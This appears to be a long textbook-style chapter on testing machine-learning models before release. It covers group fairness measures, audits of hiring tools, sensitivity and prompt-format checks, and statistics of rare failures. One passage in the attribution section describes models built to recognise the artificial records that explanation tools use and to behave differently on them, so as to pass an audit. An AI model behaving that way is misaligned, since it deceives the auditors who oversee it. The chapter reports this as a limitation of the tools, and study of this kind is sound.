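Both sides described the data correctly. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, which showed that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score that is equally precise for both groups must have unequal error rates at any threshold. Her figures imply false-positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white ones, and the gap persisted at a threshold of 7. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, the odds of a false positive were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

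The identity accounts for only part of that gap. If precision and recall had both been equal across the two groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, (0.51 / 0.49) / (0.39 / 0.61), but the observed ratio was about 1.9. The rest of the gap is mainly because COMPAS identified a larger share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants, which a different threshold or model could have changed.

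How much an unequal error rate matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose a court added 12 months to the sentence of every defendant rated high-risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23) = 2.6 months more than white defendants, which seems a strong reason to care about false-positive rates in sentencing. In the hospital, flagged patients get help, so errors mainly harm the patients the model misses, and recall is the first measure to compare between groups.

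Chouldechova suggests that the best compromise may be to let precision differ between groups and equalise the error rates, for example by using a different threshold for each group. But two defendants with the same risk may then be treated differently because of their race. She also points out that a court without such a tool relies on human judgement, which tends to be less accurate and may also be biased.

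### Looking for a fairer model

Separate thresholds can also be unlawful. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 agreement between the consumer lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to investigate Upstart's lending model, which used information about where applicants had gone to college. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. In such cases, US law may require a company to adopt a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. The investigators rejected methods that use race to adjust a model, because those could themselves break lending law. Instead, they tried many combinations of inputs and measured the gap each one produced.

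They found an alternative with a loss of performance they considered acceptable, but by then Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues think a blind search through the inputs is slow and may miss better options. They want developers to work out which decision caused a gap, such as the choice of label or data collection method, and change it. Forcing a chosen measure to be equal across groups can hide the cause of the gap.

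Their own teaching suggests that this is difficult. After a lecture on the subject, 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, tried to trace harms to their causes. Many offered only general explanations, such as "biased data", and equally general remedies. Still, the Upstart search shows a practical use for the collections of equally accurate models described in the previous section. A hospital with ten equally accurate models can compare their gaps between groups and choose the model with the smallest, provided that it measures that model's gap again on fresh data.

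### Small groups

A gap in test results may be due to chance, and a real gap may not appear. Suppose that 600 of the hospital's 10,000 test patients speak little of the local language. Thirty of them fell ill, matching the overall base rate of 5%, and the model found 18. Recall for this group is 60%, compared with 71% (332 of 470) for everyone else.

The rough 95% interval for the small group is 42% to 78%. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 29 points worse to 7 points better, so the hospital can't tell whether the model serves these patients much worse than everyone else or slightly better.

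Many teams would report this result as "no significant difference", which a reader could easily mistake for a pass. If the model's true recall were 60% for the small group and 70% for the rest, a test of this size would detect the gap only about 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 290 ill patients from the small group, or 5,800 patients in all, almost ten times as many as the hospital has. The precision of the bias check depends on the number of ill people in the smallest group, so the check can be almost uninformative even when the overall test is large.

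Bellibatlu and colleagues report an interval for every gap between groups and allow a check to be inconclusive, as well as pass or fail. Their checks on survey data from 4,096 people were inconclusive. On 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, they found a gap in AUC of 0.26 between subgroups, which clearly failed the check.

Combinations of groups make the shortage worse. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 combinations, with 12 or 13 ill patients in each on average. At a recall of 70%, the interval for a typical combination would be about 25 points either way, and many combinations would have only two or three ill patients. Checking the broad categories alone is not a safe substitute. Suppose there are equal numbers of ill patients in each of these four cells:

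| Recall | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 65 and over | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| All ages | 70% | 70% | 70% |

There is no gap between men and women or between old and young people, but younger women and older men are each 20 points worse off than younger men and older women.

Testing every combination brings the opposite risk of finding gaps that don't exist. If the model treated everyone equally and the hospital ran 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. One sensible approach is to choose in advance the few groups there is a specific reason to worry about, and collect extra cases from them. For example, a hospital that suspects a language problem can pull several years of records for the patients it might affect without enlarging the rest of the test.

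### When the label is wrong for one group

All the measures except selection rates rely on the recorded outcome being correct. The fourth premise behind a release is that the labels record what matters for everyone affected, and a bias check that uses those labels cannot test this premise.

Chouldechova raises this problem with COMPAS, because a court wants to know who will reoffend, but the data show only whom the police caught. According to the FBI statistics she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 60% of Black and 60% of white defendants reoffended, and that police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of exactly 51% and 39%. The Broward County data contain no evidence that this happened, but they can't rule it out. If it did happen, both sides were arguing over incorrect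 error rates.

One well-documented case of bias involves commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used example that affected millions of people. They compared Black and white patients with the same risk score and found, from signs of uncontrolled illness in their records, that the Black patients were considerably sicker. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

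The software predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Cost is a convenient label because every insurer records it and sick people tend to cost more. But *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that unequal access to care makes white patients more likely to seek treatment, so they have higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. The software learned this difference along with the other factors that affect cost.

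An invented example shows how such a model gets through a bias check. Two groups have 1,000 members each, and 200 people in each group are seriously ill. Treatment costs at least $10,000 a year. Everyone in group A who needs treatment gets it, but only half of those in group B do. A model predicts cost perfectly and flags everyone above $5,000:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 200 |
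| High cost, and flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Precision and recall for high cost | 100% | 100% |
| False-positive rate for high cost | 0% | 0% |
| Recall for serious illness | 100% | 50% |

The model predicts cost perfectly for both groups. The real software was not perfect, but *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients.

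Bellibatlu and colleagues say that standard parity checks could not have detected the problem in the real model, which was calibrated within groups. They are right about every measure that uses the cost label. Selection rates can be calculated without a label, and in the example above they differ by a factor of two, which would fail the four-fifths rule. But the developers could correctly answer that fewer people in group B have high costs. If instead 400 people in group B were ill and half of them got treatment, the model would flag 200 people in each group. The selection rates would match, but the model would miss 200 ill people, all in group B.

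Finding the problem requires a second measure of need that doesn't depend on the first. Obermeyer and colleagues took theirs from health records. The second measure can be flawed too. A count of diagnosed conditions depends on people having seen a doctor, so it probably understates illness among those with poor access to care, though less severely than cost does.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the result, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target reduced bias on one measure by more than four fifths, without a fairness constraint or separate threshold.

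The sepsis label that depends on someone ordering cultures and antibiotics has a similar weakness. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in one group of patients, the label will omit some of that group's cases, and the model's recall for that group will look better than it is.

### Language models as recruiters

Testers can check a language model for bias more directly by changing only the name on a CV. Economists have long sent employers paired applications of this kind to detect discrimination. The two versions describe equally qualified people, so base rates can't differ and the conflict between measures doesn't arise. Any consistent difference in interview rates is an effect of the name.

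Studies from 2023 found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most of the difference between groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this holds when the task looks more like real recruitment. They gave models CVs from information technology workers, with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each request included one of four warnings against bias. In the simple version of the task, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points in all four openly available models.

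The researchers then added the kind of detail an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gap, but it came back when the request also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that condition the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

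Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. Gaps also appeared when CVs had no names but mentioned membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Deleting names from CVs therefore does not reliably remove the gaps.

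Reading the models' explanations didn't help to detect the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 CVs changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but the model's explanations all sounded sensible and never mentioned either.

What did work was a change inside the model. Karvonen and Marks recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, for examples associated with each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that roughly represents race or sex. While the model runs, they replace each activation v with

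v − (v · u − b) × u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. This sets the component along u to a neutral value and leaves the rest unchanged. The gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

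Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues, also from 2025, which included job descriptions and locations and found smaller differences, of only 1 to 2 points. Their own tests mostly left out the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters would supply, and compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, so their figures are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting result is that models that passed with a simple request did not necessarily pass with a realistic one, and the researchers could not predict which details would bring the gap back. An employer would have to test the exact request it plans to use, and test again after editing it.

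The same gap in percentage points can pass or fail the four-fifths rule, because the rule uses the ratio of the two groups' rates. Interview rates of 61% and 50% give a ratio of 0.82, which passes, while 21% and 10% give 0.48, which fails. An 11-point gap is therefore much more serious for an employer that interviews few applicants.

### New York's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who rely on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For tools that produce a score, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the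 audit. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only this kind of bias, and only for race and gender.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits and found 116, covering tools used by about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, so the missing audits don't prove that the other companies broke it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty. Of the audits found, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

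Missing data make even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the limits for each group. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are of unknown group, the true selection rate lies between

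s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

If 40 of the 100 applicants known to be in a group were selected, and another 100 applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption, which they concede is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

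The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often don't appear. This avoids publishing a ratio based on a handful of people, but then nobody checks how those applicants fare. Auditors may pool data from several employers, and a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. At least one generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which produces ratios that contain no information about the tool. Since employers set their own cut-offs, the share of applicants above the median may also have little to do with who gets an interview.

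The city's enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The department waited for complaints before investigating, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

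The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day apply to employers who skip the audit or fail to publish it, but not to those whose published ratios are low.

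## Sensitivity of predictions to inputs and settings

Sensitivity checks change an input or setting and compare the results, keeping the model fixed rather than retraining it. One such check changes only the name on a CV and compares the decisions. Others change a measurement, the decision threshold or the wording of a request. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis. Suppose a patient's blood pressure and pulse readings may both be slightly off. Uncertainty analysis might show that the true risk score could be anywhere from 6% to 13%. Sensitivity analysis would show how much of that range comes from each reading.

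### One input at a time

The simplest check changes one input and holds the rest fixed. For the hospital's formula, calculus gives the answer directly. If a patient's heart rate rises by one beat per minute, the risk rises by about

w₂ × risk × (1 − risk).

With w₂ = 0.03, that is 0.14 percentage points for a patient whose risk is 5%, and 0.75 points, about five times as much, for one whose risk is 50%. This analysis is local, meaning that its result holds only near the case the tester started from, even with a formula this simple.

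Local analysis also misses most combinations of inputs. If every input has a range of the same length, the possible combinations form a cube. A tester who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time stays within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half the cube when there are three inputs, but only a quarter of one percent when there are ten. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third used one-at-a-time methods for sensitivity analysis, although fewer than a tenth of the papers had a clearly linear model.

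The unexplored space matters when the effect of one input depends on another, as when low blood pressure is much more alarming in a patient with a fast pulse. If the effects simply add up, leaving the space unexplored is harmless because the tester can measure each input's effect separately across that input's whole range. Modellers keep moving one input at a time partly because the result is easy to interpret, and partly because moving many at once is more likely to crash the model. Saltelli and colleagues consider the crashes useful because they reveal programming errors.

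### Inputs that act together

An extreme case is the function f = x₁ × x₂, where the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Starting from (0, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so a one-at-a-time check detects no effect from either. But moving x₁ from 1 to −1 while x₂ stays at 1 changes the output from 1 to −1.

Global analysis avoids this dependence on a starting point by varying all the inputs together. Its most common form divides up the variance of the output, using two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, give the formulas. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ,

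first-order index: Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

total index: Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y).

The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed Xᵢ. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone fixed everything else. The gap between them is the part that Xᵢ contributes only in combination with other inputs. For the product, the calculation goes as follows:

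1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. The output therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
2. For any fixed x₁, the average output is x₁ × 0 = 0. This average never varies, so S₁ = 0.
3. For any fixed x₂, the output still has a variance of x₂² × 1/3, which averages 1/9 over all values of x₂. So T₁ = (1/9) / (1/9) = 1.

By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1, so all of the variance comes from the interaction. An analyst who computed only first-order indices would make the same mistake as one who started from (0, 0).

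If the inputs range from 0 to 2 instead, both first-order indices become 3/7 and both total indices 4/7, even though the function is the same. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities* (2017) uses the same product to show how uncertainty about the input distributions affects the indices. The indices therefore depend on the population as well as the model, so a hospital with different patients would have to recompute them.

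For a real model, testers estimate the indices by sampling. They draw two random sets of N cases. For each input, they copy the first set and replace that input's column with the one from the second set. They then run the model on both sets and all the copies. To estimate an input's total index, they take half the average squared difference between the outputs for the first set and for that input's altered copy, then divide by the variance of the output. With d inputs, this takes N × (d + 2) runs, or 160,000 for 30 inputs and 5,000 cases. That many runs requires little computation for a risk formula but a great deal for a large language model.

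Variance may also be the wrong quantity to divide among the inputs. Owen, Dick and Chen (2013) developed alternatives in *Higher order Sobol' indices* after an engineering student asked which inputs matter most for extreme outputs. The hospital might ask the same question, because its nurses act on the highest risks, not on ordinary variation among healthy patients.

### Combinations that never occur

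The formulas assume that the inputs are independent. When they aren't, an interaction's contribution can be negative, and *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) notes that this makes the indices ambiguous as measures of importance. Swapping a column's values between patients also creates impossible patients, such as a toddler with an adult's height.

Unrealistic combinations can make a model look either too sensitive or too steady. Suppose two monitors record the same patient's pulse as x₁ and x₂, and consider two possible scores:

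| Score | The pulse really rises by 10 | The tester raises x₁ alone by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x₁ − 4x₂ | +10 | +50 |
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | +10 | +5 |

The test exaggerates the first score's response to a real change fivefold and halves the second's. The figure of +50 is still useful because it shows what would happen if one monitor came loose. The tester has to decide which changes can happen on the ward. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly say that anyone evaluating a model for a particular application needs to know which changes should affect the output and which should not.

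### Changes with a known right response

Software engineers have long tested programs this way when they lack correct answers to compare with. A metamorphic test changes an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea to language processing in a method called CheckList, which has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as a negative review.
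- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its tone more positive.

Only the first type needs labels, so testers can run the other two on any number of unlabelled messages.

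In 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rate the tone of a text. Changing a place name changed the rating in 7% to 21% of cases, and swapping two neighbouring letters did so in 6% to 10%. After the testers added a negative phrase, Google's program rated 35% of messages as noticeably more positive. In the same study, a team that had already tested its own commercial program extensively found new errors when it used CheckList. The products are long out of date, but this last result probably still applies.

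The hospital could run an invariance test that converts blood sugar from one unit to another and checks that the predicted risk stays the same. It could also run a directional test that lowers a patient's oxygen level and checks that the risk doesn't fall. Doctors have to choose the directions carefully. Very low and very high blood sugar are both dangerous, for example, so the right response to an increase depends on where the patient started. Neither type of test can replace tests with known answers, because a model that gives every input the same output would pass both.

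### Flip rates

To summarise such tests in one number, Bellibatlu and colleagues use the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which a change reverses the decision:

flip rate = cases with a different decision after the change / all cases tested.

They average this over a set of changes that should make no difference, and by default require the average to be below 5%. They stress that the result depends on the chosen changes as much as on the model. Random noise, which they used as a baseline, cannot replace changes that hospitals actually go through, such as a new system of diagnosis codes.

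The default limit is too lenient for a model that flags few people. The hospital's model flags 1,000 patients in 10,000, so a change could remove 490 of those flags and produce a flip rate of only 4.9%. Averaging across changes can also hide a bad result. If one change reverses 20% of decisions and four others reverse none, the average is 4%. It would be safer to report each change separately and to count lost flags as a share of all flags.

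A flip rate can also measure the effect of changing the threshold. The inputs stay the same, and decisions flip only for patients whose scores fall between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold from 10% to 8%, which raises the number of flagged patients from 1,000 to 1,400 out of 10,000. The flip rate is 4%, but the nurses have 40% more patients to check.

Bellibatlu and colleagues try thresholds from 10% to 90%, and by default a model fails if any of them flips more than 10% of decisions. This seems a poor test of a model's quality. A model that assigns only risks of 1% or 99% would pass easily even if it was badly overconfident, while a well-calibrated model that gives many patients a risk of 20% or 30% could fail. A high flip rate mainly means that the choice of threshold will affect many patients. That is useful for a hospital to know before releasing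 a model like ADNEX, because clinicians disagree widely about the threshold.

### The worst small change

Testing a few chosen changes, or random ones, can't show how much damage the worst change would do. Suppose a model has 30 inputs, and small errors in each can shift s, the sum inside the hospital's formula, by 0.1 in either direction. Random errors mostly cancel, so s typically moves by about 0.1 × √30 ≈ 0.55. A patient with a risk of 5% would then get a score of roughly 3% or 8%. If all 30 errors raise s, it rises by 3 and the score becomes 51%.

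When every input changes slightly, the largest possible change in the output grows with the number of inputs, while the typical change grows only with the square root of that number. An image has many thousands of pixels, which helps explain how changes too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. To find them, a tester repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that changes the output most. If the search fails, a harmful change may still exist, and ruling it out requires a proof that covers every change within the chosen size limit.

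Whether this matters depends on where the inputs come from. A faulty thermometer and 29 other instruments are unlikely to all err in the worst direction at once, but someone writing spam or a fraudulent insurance claim can keep revising it until a version gets through.

### Steady because it ignores something

A sensitivity check needs input changes that should alter the prediction as well as changes that should not. A model that ignores blood pressure has a flip rate of zero when only blood pressure is varied, so it would pass any test that varies blood pressure and checks only that predictions stay the same. Yet it would miss a patient's internal bleeding if no other input showed signs of it.

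In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained several kinds of model on two public data sets of about 21,000 and 31,000 records. With guidance from doctors, they made artificial records of patients with dangerous or rapidly worsening readings. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in these cases. TechTarget reported that the models raised no alert for dangerously slow breathing or low blood sugar. Models that predict whether cancer patients will survive five years had similar failures.

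An ordinary test set could easily miss this, because few records show any particular kind of emergency. Only about 13% of the patients had died in the first intensive-care data set and in the larger cancer data set, which covers breast cancer. The 66% shows that the models had not learned some things any doctor knows. But it doesn't estimate how many real emergencies they would miss, because the artificial records have the weakness described above. Some of them changed only one attribute, and a real patient who is barely breathing usually has other abnormal readings that a model could pick up. Even so, an early-warning model may have to give a warning when only one reading has changed.

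### What a model relies on

Attribution tools estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. They suit models that are too complex to understand by reading them. The two best known are LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies most like the original record, and presents the weights in that sum as the explanation.

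SHAP is based on a method for sharing winnings among the members of a team. It reveals the patient's inputs to the model one at a time, fills in the missing ones with values from other patients, and records how much the average output changes at each step. An input's contribution is its average change over all possible orders, though in practice SHAP approximates this average. For x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1), revealing one input leaves the average output at 0, and then revealing the other raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a contribution of 0.5. At (0, 0), both get zero.

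Attribution tools help find suspicious inputs. If the hospital had used the locker numbers that leaked patients' outcomes, an attribution tool would probably have ranked them as the most influential input, and someone would have asked why.

A list without suspicious inputs is much weaker evidence. Both tools run the model mostly on artificial records, and researchers have demonstrated models that exploit this. Such a model classifies each record as real or artificial, then bases its output on a forbidden input, such as race, for real records and on a harmless input for artificial ones. The explanation shows the harmless input because it drives the output on the artificial records. A model is unlikely to develop this behaviour by accident, but a supplier could build it in to pass an audit.

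A model's reliance on a characteristic can also stay hidden even when nobody has tried to hide it. If a model infers race from postcodes, the tool will correctly show that postcodes matter, but a reader may not realise that they stand in for race. When two inputs carry the same information, the tool may split the measured importance between them so that neither looks important.

Bellibatlu and colleagues include SHAP in their checks before release. They measure how often a patient's most influential input is among the three most influential overall, and by default require at least 80%. As they point out, this measures whether the explanations agree with one another, not whether they match how the model reaches its decisions. Changing an input in realistic ways, or retraining without it and comparing the results, is a better test of whether the model depends on it.

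### Prompt wording and format

A language model's inputs include the wording and layout of the request (the prompt), which users vary constantly. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest, for the model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Format sometimes also changed which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time.

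Those models are now several generations old, and the scoring may partly explain their sensitivity to wording. Sclar and colleagues mostly took the permitted option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without letting it write a reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods, and programs that look for an answer in one exact form, exaggerate the effect of wording.

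Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge's verdicts closely matched those of human annotators. On mathematics problems, a conventional scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as steady as the judge's. The models were newer than those in Sclar and colleagues' study, so it's unclear from these results how much of the 76-point gap in that study came from scoring.

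Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, isolated the effect of scoring more directly. They asked five small models to reason before answering the ARC-Challenge questions, but kept a scoring program that read only the first character of each reply. A reply that began "Let's compare the options" therefore counted as wrong. Average accuracy was 14%, compared with 80% for other prompts. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised it to 76%.

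Some of the effect of changing the prompt seems to be real. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the gap between the best and worst scores across four other prompt variants was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which is almost twice its size. Among ten models, size poorly predicted how much scores varied, though ten is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Scoring may still account for part of these gaps. The largest gap, 92 points, was for a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

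*One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. Each model is also given an instruction describing the kind of comparison. With about 40 instructions for each of 11 tasks, a tester could choose instructions that ranked any of the six models first, including models that came last with the standard instructions. The scoring of written answers can't explain this result, because these models don't write any. All six were small, and the finding may not extend to larger models.

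The strongest models of 2025 were much steadier on at least one test. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, presented alone, with detailed instructions to reason like an expert, or with an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Statistical tests confirmed that any real differences between the prompts were smaller than two points. For two small models that scored around 60%, the differences were not significant, but the tests could not rule out differences of two points or more. Scores near 100% leave little room for variation, so the result may not carry over to tasks that the best models still often get wrong.

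A team preparing to release a product can avoid most of these difficulties by testing several wordings that users might write and reporting the range of scores. It should also keep the full replies, so that when a score drops it can check the scoring program for errors before attributing the drop to the model.

A model's average score can stay steady across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, annotators marked the replies to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. These reversals largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but a person who asks a question once gets only one of the 12 answers.

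## Rare failures and effects that appear only in use

Some failures are so rare that a test may not contain any. Suppose the hospital most fears that the model will give a patient a risk below 1% and the patient will die within a day, and this happened to none of the 10,000 test patients. The usual formula for error bars then gives a useless interval of zero width, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often the failure occurs.

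### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of such a failure for each patient. If the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. In a hospital that admits 50,000 patients a year, that would mean 15 deaths a year if every failure were fatal. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

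Many good models would fail that test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 cases without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its true rate must be about 1 in 1.3 million, a thirteenth of the hospital's limit. Allowing one failure lets more good models pass, but the test then needs about 474,000 cases.

The rule also assumes that future patients come from the same source as the test patients, that someone notices every failure, and that the model stays the same.

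### Aircraft software

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied such limits to systems like flight controls. A typical requirement is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a failure-free test long enough to satisfy the rule of three would take three times as long.

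Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how software improves as developers test and repair it. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A system that handles ten inputs per second needs that chance to be about 3 in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued that far, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that a trend seen over six repairs continues as the failure rate falls by another eleven powers of ten.

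Testing is much quicker for a system that rarely receives an input. If an input arrives once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait for a failure during testing drops to 16 days. The hospital's model is closer to this case, since a computer could score 300,000 patients in minutes, but the hospital does not know the outcomes of that many patients.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more hopefully that measurement is practical in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The two positions are compatible, because a modest level of reliability can still be practical to measure. Supporting a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000, for example, takes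 3,000 cases without a failure, which many teams can collect.

### Miles without a driver

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the same sums for autonomous cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The miles needed for 95% confidence depend on the claim:

| Claim about the cars | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for injuries |
|---|---|---|
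| No worse than human drivers, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

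Detecting a small improvement takes billions of miles, but if the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

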